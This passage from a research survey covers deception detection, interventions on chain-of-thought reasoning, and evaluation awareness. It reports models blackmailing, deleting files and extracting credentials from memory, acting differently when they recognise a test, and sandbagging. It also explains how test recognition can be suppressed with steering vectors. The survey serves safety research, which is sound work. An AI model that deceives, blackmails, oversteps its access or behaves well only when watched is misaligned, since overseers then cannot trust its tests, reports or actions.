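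Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling a statement strategic deception requires claiming that the model believes something else and wants to keep its audience from believing it. They borrow a distinction from animal research between conditioned responses and behavior that depends on what others believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no thought of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly isn't fooled, that suggests a conditioned response. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and stops when the bluff can't work.

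They apply this to a model that learned to assess loan applications under a biased reward. The model described applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which got it past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have learned a reflex for describing some people harshly. To distinguish these, one could tell the model that no monitor will read its summary. As in the causal definition of agency, this changes the expected consequences of the model's behaviour, in this case its effect on another mind. If the model then stated nationality openly, the concealment probably depended on the audience, and if the harsh language stayed the same, a reflex would be more likely.

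Smith and colleagues recommend such counterfactual scenarios, but warn that a prompt can change what a model believes. An experimenter who sees a model contradict itself across two contexts may conclude that it lied, even though it was sincere both times. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions could differ from its conduct in the exercise for the same reason. If so, it is misleading to speak of what the model "really" believed about the maintainer, because it did not hold one belief throughout.

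Some decisions don't require knowing what the model believes. A company deciding whether to give Mythos 5 unsupervised internet access needs to know that facts about the target didn't stop it and that a direct order usually did. Somebody who wants to predict what the model will do in an untried situation does need to attribute beliefs to it, and those attributions should be judged by whether the predictions come true.

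Smith and colleagues' remaining worry is that the models may be role-playing. Experimenters often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scene, where it may be following an instruction to play a character without intending to mislead anyone. This makes many staged examples weaker evidence of what a model would do outside fiction. But the role-play explanation is less reassuring for agents that can't reliably tell which situations are fictional. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated a live project as part of an exercise, and its code went to a real maintainer.

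## Editing a model's written reasoning

In the replays of the July incident, researchers edited a summary that Mythos 5 had written for itself and let the model continue. They can do the same with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Editing a model's written reasoning works as an intervention because each new token depends on everything the model has written so far. Suppose a researcher stops a model after its third sentence, changes "so she has 12 apples" to "so she has 15 apples", and restarts it. The model then computes its activations from the altered text and continues from there. In Pearl's notation, the researcher is measuring p(answer | prompt, do(reasoning := edited text)). Editing the text is coarser than activation patching, because changing one word changes the activations at that position in every layer.

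### Influence and faithful report

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without reporting what caused that answer. Suppose a multiple-choice prompt mentions that a professor favours B, and the model argues for B without mentioning the professor, then answers B. If deleting the argument changes the answer, the argument had an influence, but it still left out the professor. Reasoning can also correctly report how the model reached an answer without influencing it. For example, a model might write a correct account of how it added 7 and 5, although it would have answered 12 without writing anything.

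Editing a model's written reasoning tests whether that reasoning influences the answer. To test whether the reasoning accurately reports what influenced the answer, a researcher has to change a suspected cause, such as a hint in the prompt, and check whether the reasoning mentions it when it affects the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases.

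Researchers use the word "faithful" both for reasoning that the model uses and for reasoning that mentions what influenced the answer, which causes confusion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took reasoning that had failed a hint test, replaced it with three dots, and counted the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the text may still omit the hint.

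### The original tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that most later work builds on. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, and changed them in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer already matches the one after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
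- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from the mistake.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the beginning. If the wording contained a hidden code, accuracy should fall.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers, the dots should help as well.

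The last two columns of the table give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
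| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The results on the logic questions show that reasoning can influence a model's answers without making them more accurate. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign that its wording carried a hidden code. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't raise accuracy above what the model achieved with no reasoning, so they also found no sign that the model used the filler to do useful computation.

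They also found that, on six of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended more on its reasoning than the answers of smaller or larger models did. On addition problems, this dependence decreased with model size and increased with difficulty. A model has less need for written reasoning when it can already do the task without it, so these scores depend on both the model and the task.

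### Mistakes in the reasoning of newer models

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how question difficulty affects a model's response to errors in its reasoning, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder puzzles.

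The kind of mistake also differed between these tasks, so Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of task and mistake. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic. False statements in words did so 6.5% and 18.6% of the time. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of mistake, which seems too simple. On multistep arithmetic, which they rank as the hardest task, the kind of mistake made a difference of 46 percentage points, and false statements led to wrong answers less often than on the exam questions. The comparison within the exam questions is better evidence that difficulty matters, because the format and the kinds of mistake stay the same. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and it rose as subjects got harder for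 the model.

When the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and corrected it. In the second case the model did use the text. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the recoveries into these two groups, but the share it classed as ignoring the mistake went from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. (The instructions that gave the high figure agreed best with human readers.)

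Correction matters more in models trained to reason at length. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models with seven kinds of edit to their reasoning, including inserting wrong steps, invented facts and paragraphs from Wikipedia. They made each edit at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. The models nearly always recovered, but all nine had already solved every problem used in the test, so the problems were fairly easy for the larger models.

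Sentences expressing doubt, which normally make up about 15% of the reasoning, became much more common just after an edit. For example, after an invented fact about multiplication, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original problem. Someone who checked only the final answer would conclude that the reasoning hadn't mattered.

More recently, paraphrasing has also lowered accuracy, more consistently than any other edit, and early paraphrasing often shortened the reasoning by about 60%. The rewriting removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 7% of sentences. This would explain the effects more simply than a hidden code in the original wording.

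Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps models recover by adding the word "Wait" after each edit to the models' reasoning on logic problems. When the edit came early in the reasoning, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points if the edit had introduced an unrelated topic, but by only 0.9 points if it had introduced a wrong step. Models already recovered from most wrong steps without the added word, which left little room for improvement. The results are therefore good evidence that doubt helps models recover from distractions, but only weak evidence that it helps them recover from errors.

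### Computation behind filler

The 2023 result on filler doesn't hold for many newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in the open model DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler dots. They then took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the stored attention keys and values at the dots from the first problem's run into the second's. In the second run, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the candidate tokens. The model gave that answer outright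 in only 6.4% of cases, but the rise in rank is good evidence that the activations at the dots contained results that the model used.

Filler is still a poor substitute for written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler did not improve a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on arithmetic, and on the tasks where filler helped, the model did better with written reasoning. In one of Greenblatt's tests, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%. But since some models can compute intermediate results while processing meaningless tokens, they might also do so while processing meaningful ones. A chain of thought could then influence the answer and still omit some of the steps that produced it.

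### Resampling a sentence

Cutting the reasoning short and demanding an answer can miss a sentence whose effect comes later. A plan such as "let me convert this to decimal first" does nothing for the answer until the model has carried it out. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. For each sentence S, they

1. kept everything before S and sampled 100 continuations, in which the model wrote its own replacement for S;
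2. kept S as well and sampled another 100;
3. discarded continuations from the first set whose replacement meant much the same as S;
4. compared the final answers in the two sets.

If p(a) is the share of answer a with S in place and p′(a) its share without S, then

importance(S) = Σₐ p′(a) · ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

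Suppose that 80 of the 100 continuations with S answer 19 and the other 20 answer 20. Of the 100 without it, 40 begin by restating S, which leaves 60. Of these, 24 answer 19 and 36 answer 20, or 40% and 60%. The importance of S is

0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 0.38

If the 40 restatements had been kept, and 32 of them had led to the answer 19, the shares would have been 56% and 44%, and the score would have been only 0.15. The score can't be negative, so chance differences between the samples push it above zero even for a sentence with no effect. With these sample sizes and two possible answers, those differences would add about 0.01 on average.

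Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, needs only three bits. The chance that the model would eventually answer correctly fell until sentence 13, then rose sharply when the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

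Across the 20 chains, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had more influence than calculations. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still score low, because the model will do it anyway once it has chosen the plan.

The main drawback is the amount of compute required, as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The average chain had 144 sentences, so scoring all of them takes about 14,400 continuations. Another drawback is that the model can restate a deleted idea several sentences later, much as a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

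### Why a hand-written edit may fail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with restatement by resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. It tested four open reasoning models on the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

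The result from Macar and colleagues supports the conclusion that writing about self-preservation doesn't drive the blackmail. They conclude more broadly that self-preservation doesn't seem to drive it in any meaningful way, but a model could be disposed to avoid replacement without writing about it. Changing the threat in the prompt is a better test of that disposition.

The researchers also compared ways of inserting a sentence that might discourage blackmail or leaking, for example by expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, or taken from different models or the same model's other runs, had little effect on the final decision. The researchers also had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point in its reasoning, and kept one with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

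A hand-written sentence may be one the model would almost never produce at that point in its reasoning, much like an off-distribution activation. The model's later text may ignore or contradict it. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. But the two kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%), so the models seem to have returned to their earlier plans after many of the hand-written edits.

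A resampled sentence may also be more specific than a hand-written one. For example, an ethical concern that the model raises itself may mention the executive's family, while the hand-written version mentions only ethics in general. Rewriting the resampled sentences in another style while keeping their content would show how much of the difference comes from fluency. Hand-written edits are still the right test for some purposes because, as Jia and Mu point out, agents often have to continue from text they didn't write, such as a web page or another agent's notes.

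Resampling can also show how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought written with the hint in the prompt that never mentioned it. They copied the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer became gradually more common as they copied more sentences. The hint had therefore influenced many small choices in the reasoning, and those choices affected the answer even when the hint was no longer in the prompt.

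### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared edits to reasoning with edits to activations in one setting. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20b and a key-and-door maze like those of Arghal and colleagues, with one fixed 9×9 layout. At every step, the model reasoned and then chose one of four moves. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and measured the probability of each move. The most probable move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

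They first combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, which had ended in a different move. The model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the copied reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for that prompt. This held even when they copied only the first tenth of the reasoning. Early reasoning mostly describes the map, so the model may have taken its position from the copied text instead of the prompt.

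The researchers then added one sentence to the model's reasoning, claiming that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. The model switched to that move every time when its probability for its original choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had a much smaller effect. The researchers made these edits at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was.

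| Edit to the activations | Changed the move to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of equal length | 3.6% |
| Copying a few dimensions from another decision | 0% |
| Copying everything at the 12 tokens from another decision | 20.8% |

The comparison gives text edits an advantage over activation edits. The added sentence names a move just before the model has to choose, and the model has no chance to reject it, whereas the reasoning models in other experiments often rejected such additions. The activation edits leave thousands of earlier tokens intact, which later computation can still use. The probe also measured how settled the model's choice was, not which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues accept that the activations may still matter and conclude only that these edits don't control the move.

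They also asked whether the model fails because it lacks information or because it doesn't use what it has. They estimated its beliefs about the state of the maze with probes, and inferred from its moves how much it values each state. The belief-action gap is

R = maxₐ′ E[ g(a′) ] − E[ g(a) ]

where g(a′) is the inferred value of the state that move a′ leads to, a is the move the model made, and E averages over the states it might believe it is in. In their constructed example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

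The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the probes became worse at locating the agent. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because they fitted separate values before and after reasoning, which predicted only 29% and 45% of the model's moves, respectively.

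The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. In a subset of decisions, the researchers asked about nearby walls, the key and the door as the reasoning progressed. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 happened while all six answers were correct. In three other cases, the model walked into a wall that it could correctly report when asked. The model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked, so these cases show that the information was available but not that the model was using it when it moved.

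In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in ordinary reasoning. A probe could distinguish correct chains of thought from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the models expressed almost as much confidence in the incorrect ones (4.55 out of 5) as in the correct ones (4.87). The researchers could not use the probe's signal to correct the errors.

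## Changing internal states during safety tests

A model may behave well in a safety test because it would behave well anywhere, or because it has recognised the test. Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a line was added to its prompt to tell it that it was in a benchmark. Researchers with access to a model's activations can run the opposite experiment by suppressing the model's internal recognition of the test, without changing the prompt, and checking whether it behaves worse.

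Models' internal states contain information about whether a prompt is a test, which an intervention could suppress. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and correctly classified current safety tests as tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found more stated awareness of being tested in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Its reasoning mentioned both Apollo and METR by name.

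Filtering the training data may not remove this awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which the model's awareness rose during training even though every training example mentioning evaluation had been discarded.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic has reported experiments of this kind in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the procedure in detail:

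1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they describe a test. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI simply having a conversation.
2. Subtract the activations on the ordinary prompt from those on the test prompt to get a steering vector v for each layer.
3. Multiply all the vectors by one number c, chosen so that a strength of 1 matches the average length of an activation in the middle layer.
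4. Run the safety test while subtracting a tenth of the rescaled vector at each layer, so that h̃ = h − 0.1cv.
5. Run the same test with no intervention, and again with control vectors, and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

A strength of 0.1 was roughly the most that Opus 4.6 could take before its outputs became noticeably strange.

Anthropic made its control vectors, which it calls random vectors, by the same method as the test vectors, but from pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In one respect they are better controls than random directions, because they come from real differences between sentences. They could still disturb the model less than the test vectors do, which was Ferrara's objection to controls matched only on length.

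Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of untouched runs, 3% of runs with a control vector and 7% of runs with the test vector subtracted. The control accounts for one point of the increase, so the best estimate of the effect specific to the test vector is 7 − 3 = 4 points.

Subtracting a fixed amount along a direction v is also different from deleting v, which sets the activation's component along v to 0. If a test prompt puts the activation at 2 along v and an ordinary prompt puts it at 0, subtracting 5 during the test leaves it at −3. Neither prompt produces that state, which may correspond to unusual confidence that nobody is testing the model.

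### Results in successive Claude models

Anthropic's main test is an automated audit. One AI system invents situations and plays the user, and another scores how the model behaves. Anthropic tried four vectors on Opus 4.6, and only the one from the pair quoted above had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The other three vectors had much smaller effects on both measures, as did the controls.

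In most of the added misbehaviour, Opus 4.6 cooperated with other people's harmful aims, either by helping users who wanted to misuse it or by following harmful system prompts. Deception and power-seeking increased less. In three scripted scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic suppressed.

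Opus 4.6 may have refrained from blackmail partly because it still recognised the scenario as a test, which makes the result weaker evidence of good character than it seems. To check for awareness that the model didn't mention, Anthropic had another model describe Opus 4.6's activations in words at 50 randomly chosen tokens. It counted a run as aware if any description mentioned a test. Suppression substantially lowered the share of aware runs, but the share remained fairly high.

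That count could also be too high. If a description wrongly mentioned a test 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 39% of runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware by mistake.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the test vectors | Short system prompts and sentences | Matched prompts written by an automated pipeline |
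| Vectors that clearly raised misbehaviour | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Largest increases | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Cooperation with misuse |
| Misbehaviour with suppression, compared with untouched models | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Suppression also raised Mythos Preview's average deception score a little, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

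The table can't show whether Mythos Preview's good behaviour depends more on recognising tests than Opus 4.6's does, because Anthropic had changed the vectors, the way it normalised activations and some of the audit scenarios. Two of the three new vectors were also only loosely related to tests. One contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the other came from descriptions of an agent that changes its conduct when observed. A model could become less careful because it no longer expects anyone to check its work, even if it has no view about whether the situation is a test.

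Later in April, suppression raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. This matters more than another rise in cooperation with misuse would, because a model can deceive without being given a harmful request.

Evaluation awareness remained common after that. In June, Anthropic's summary of its Mythos 5 assessment called the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading significant. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

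### A model whose behaviour outside tests is known

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it were fully convinced that a scenario was real, so the suppression experiments can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) solved this by training a model organism that writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in ordinary use.

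Hua and colleagues first trained the model on documents that described it as having this habit and as recognising a particular cue as a sign of a test, and then trained it to act on the habit. The cue was a mention of "Wood Labs", as de la Fuente explains in a summary of the study. The researchers also trained the model to keep acting as if it were being tested whenever the cue was present, even if a user told it that it was now deployed. A capable model that suspects a test would probably not believe such a statement either.

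Steering overrode the cue, and the model wrote code as it does in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues had built the vector from the original model, before any of this training, so the vector could not contain the learned link between tests and type hints. It presumably acted on a more general representation of tests that the new behavior had come to depend on. In practice, a developer could build the vector from an early version of a model and apply it to the finished one, where later training might have made the representation harder to find.

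The study shows that suppression can reveal a behaviour that depends on recognising a test. It is less informative about how much of a normal model's good behaviour depends on this recognition. The researchers trained the model so that its use of type hints depended on recognising a test, whereas a normal model might refuse to help with a crime for several reasons at once, and removing one of them might not change its behaviour.

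*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a less favourable result for steering. It describes a model whose outputs contain a marker more often when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset, while steering vectors worked less well. A line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect than the line denying an evaluation, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a deployed model.

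The two studies are consistent if the second model treated its prompt as true and the first had learned not to. When a model treats its prompt as true, changing the prompt is simpler than changing internal states and disturbs the model less. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that another prompt change eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable open-weight models. The change removed system prompt instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. The study also found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was, so test designers may be spending effort on the wrong details.

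### Suppressing caution along with awareness

In an ordinary conversation, a model may notice that a request is contrived, that the user's story has gaps and that somebody seems to be leading it towards a bad answer. These are signs of a test, but also of a real attempt at manipulation. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic raises the possibility that considering whether it is in a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would do the same in real use.

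If so, suppression makes the model worse at spotting bad intent, and the test overstates how much the model would misbehave outside it. The results for Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. Misbehaviour increased most where the model had to recognise someone else's harmful purpose, and barely changed in the scripted scenarios, where the model would have had to choose to do harm itself.

Researchers could check this by applying the same vector to real misuse attempts in which the model's activations show no sign of test awareness. There would be little awareness to remove, so a rise in cooperation would have to come from something else, such as the model becoming worse at detecting misuse. If cooperation rose only on prompts that the model had recognised as tests, the original interpretation would be much more convincing.

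Suppression could also make a model generally less competent. To test this, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on two sets of practical biology questions, one on laboratory protocols and the other on cloning. Steering with evaluation-awareness vectors or refusal vectors did not significantly change its accuracy, so the intervention did not badly damage the model's knowledge. But multiple-choice questions like these can miss damage to longer written work, as Harabor and colleagues found with steered backdoor models. Long audit conversations also require judgement that biology questions don't test.

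### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic found clearer evidence that steering can affect caution when it studied destructive actions by an earlier version of Mythos Preview. While coding, this version sometimes overwrote another developer's work or deleted files nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers took real internal sessions, cut each one just before the destructive action, and had the model continue it many times under different kinds of steering.

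They built emotion vectors from the activations on stories about characters who felt a particular emotion. They also used persona vectors and features from a sparse autoencoder.

Vectors for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common and reduced how often the model stopped to reason before acting. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" personas. Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions push the model to act immediately, while unpleasant ones lead it to stop and consider the risk, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate.

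The activations in unsteered sessions are consistent with this account. Pleasant-emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than before a pause for thought in otherwise similar sessions, while the other two groups of vectors were less active. This makes it less likely that steering created an effect that never occurs in normal use.

All of the sessions had originally ended in a destructive action, so the rates show how steering changes behaviour in risky moments but are weak evidence about ordinary coding. Anthropic also reported the difference in rates between adding a vector and subtracting it, which doesn't show whether adding the vector causes destructive actions, subtracting it prevents them, or both. If adding "relaxed" led to destructive actions in 60% of continuations and subtracting it led to them in 40%, the difference would be 20 points whether the rate without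 steering was 40%, 50% or 60%.

The pleasant emotions that Anthropic names, such as peace and relaxation, are also calmer than the unpleasant ones, such as frustration and paranoia. Steering with a pleasant but agitated emotion, such as excitement, would help show whether pleasantness or calmness matters. To test whether steering towards calm increases destructive actions by reducing deliberation, the researchers could apply the same steering while forcing the model to reason before acting. If destructive actions became as rare as in normal sessions where the model stops to think, the loss of deliberation would probably explain most of the effect.

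Another experiment shows that it is difficult to predict a vector's effect from its label. A user had asked Mythos Preview to sign some code with credentials it didn't have. The model searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while it did so. Moderately strengthening this feature suppressed the search, although one would expect it to encourage it, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but in this case the model worked on the task by ordinary means and never considered searching memory.

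In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made misbehaviour more common, but a larger increase led to refusals. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the idea of a forbidden action and disapproval of it, with the idea having more influence at low strength and the disapproval having more at high strength.

An evaluation-awareness vector might similarly have two roles. Subtracting it could remove part of the model's suspicion of the request along with the thought "this is a test", or it could shorten the deliberation that prevents rash actions. Anthropic's cards report how often the steered models mentioned evaluation. Reporting how often they stopped to reason would also help, because a drop would point to a cause of the behavior change unrelated to tests.

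### Prevalence and effect in Mythos 5.2

The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, concerns a different measurement. An AI investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states for each audit transcript, and a judge scored evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

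The 43% counts transcripts in which the judge connected awareness to something the model did. The share with some awareness could be higher, because a transcript can score between 2 and 5 on this scale if it shows awareness that is unconnected to anything the model does. The 43% also doesn't measure a causal effect, because the judge inferred the connection from readouts of a single run and nobody removed the awareness to see whether the choice changed.

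In one of Anthropic's example audit scenarios from Mythos Preview, a user on an illegal marketplace asked the model to arrange a purchase of weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the danger of nuclear proliferation, while descriptions of its activations mentioned a safety evaluation. The model would very likely have refused a real buyer too, in which case its awareness of the test made no difference to the outcome, even though a judge could reasonably connect that awareness to the refusal.

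To see how prevalence and effect combine, let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and e the average change in its misbehaviour that recognition causes in those runs. The change in the overall misbehaviour rate is then

a × e

If recognition occurs in 43% of runs and lowers misbehaviour by one percentage point in those runs, the audit understates misbehaviour by 0.43 points. If it occurs in only 5% of runs but lowers misbehaviour by 40 points, the audit understates it by 2 points. A rise from 36% to 43% is therefore some reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much to discount the audit's results.

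Prevalence figures also depend heavily on what researchers count. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's audit turns, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations and in a majority of full investigations, each of which can contain several conversations. In real coding sessions inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 counts whole transcripts and requires that the awareness be linked to a choice, so comparing it with 7.6% would not show how much awareness had grown.

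Some evidence about the effect exists outside the card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the one-line test of Fable 5.2 is relevant to Mythos 5.2. However, peralice changed what the model had read, so the result can't be applied directly to the audit. The obvious next experiment is to suppress awareness in the scenarios that produced the 43%, with controls, and report how many of the model's choices changed.

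We can't assume even the sign of e. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes two studies with different results. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about evaluation caused a model to take fewer covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that recognising a scenario as artificial did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. When Gemini took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game, it acted unethically more often, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. A model that reacts this way may look worse in a test than it is in ordinary use, and suppressing its awareness would make it behave better.

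Results also varied in similar steering experiments on open-weight models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used probes to find activations related to test awareness, then steered several reasoning models towards and away from test awareness on realistic and hypothetical tasks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, an account of the same work on Microsoft's research site, reports that test awareness significantly affected safety and that the effect differed between models. The modest effects in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview therefore do not reliably predict the effect in Mythos 5.2, which needs to be measured separately.

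## Testing for abilities a model does not show

Safety tests also measure what a model is able to do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer. A benchmark score is at best a lower bound on this ability, because a better prompt or better tools might raise it. The score can also be too high if the model saw the questions in training or guessed well. A model may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

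### "Cannot" and "does not"

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if it does so under at least one reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability. For example, to test whether a model can translate single words from French, a researcher may tell it to act as a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt.

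The same reasoning applies to changes in a model's weights or activations. If a small change that carries little information about the task restores performance, the model probably had the ability already.

Suppose a model scores 25% on 1,000 four-choice questions about unrelated facts, which is what guessing would give. A researcher fine-tunes it on ten other questions with their answers, and it then scores 70%. That is the score of a model that knows 600 answers and guesses the rest. Picking one answer out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so

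information needed = 600 × 2 = 1,200 bits

information in the ten answers ≤ 10 × 2 = 20 bits

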